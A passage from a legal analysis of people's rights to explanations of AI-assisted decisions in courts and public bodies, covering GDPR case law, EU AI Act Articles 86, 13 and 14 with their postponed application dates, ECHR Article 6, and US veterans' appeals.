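The person affected may not be able to verify the company's account. To let her check it, an expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The Court did not make this list a minimum requirement. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law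 could not generally deny access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

This right covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that in court it would apply only to "robot judges". But the boundary may be less clear. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the Court's 2023 ruling in SCHUFA, a credit score can count as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A claimant might argue by analogy that an official who nearly always signs the tool's draft also draws strongly on it. SCHUFA concerned contracts, so it doesn't settle whether this argument would succeed.

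### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, even if those systems only advise. Metikoš and van Domselaar confirm that these systems include ones that help judges research and interpret the facts or the law. The person must get a "meaningful" explanation of how the system was used in reaching the decision and of the decision's main points.

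This wording requires a true account of the part AI played, but it does not clearly require the tool's own grounds. A court might comply by saying that software summarised the file and proposed a result, and then giving the judge's reasons. That would describe the procedure faithfully without explaining why the tool proposed that result. A litigant could reply that an explanation is hardly "meaningful" if it leaves out the reasons for the tool's recommendation. The text supports either reading, but the purpose given in the Act's preamble, helping people exercise their rights, favours the litigant's.

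Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act require transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. They mainly aim to ensure that the people using a system can understand and supervise it, so they protect litigants only indirectly. An explanation that misleads a judge about why a tool gave its answer would work against that aim, but the articles don't set a test for whether an explanation is faithful.

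The dates matter because the EU postponed many of these rules in July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, which covers Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | The main requirements for high-risk systems of the kind used in courts, including Articles 13 and 14 |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

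Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text on starting dates, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. The Article 86 right has therefore formally applied since August 2026. But it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and most of the rules defining this category don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether a litigant could successfully use the right before then.

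Tools already in use may have even longer to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, applies the Act to high-risk systems introduced before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a court adopted a tool today and left its design unchanged, litigants might have to wait until 2030 for the Act's full protection.

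One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Developers therefore have little official guidance on what counts as a sufficient explanation.

### Duties on the person who decides

Older rules on giving reasons apply whether or not a court uses AI. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives litigants the right to a reasoned judgment and to see relevant documents held by the court. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that no case law yet clarifies how these rights apply to judicial AI. A litigant could argue that a tool's analysis is one of those documents. Disclosure would show what the judge had read, but not whether the tool's stated reasons matched how it reached its result.

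The US position is similar for veterans' claims, where the Board of Veterans' Appeals must give written reasons. Branting describes a general obligation on adjudicators to justify each decision, whether or not a decision-support tool helped them. The Board could not defend a denial by saying that its software had recommended one. But this duty concerns the Board's own reasons, so the Board could probably meet it without explaining why the software recommended a denial. A veteran who suspected a hidden influence on the decision would need a different argument, such as Branting's concern about due process.
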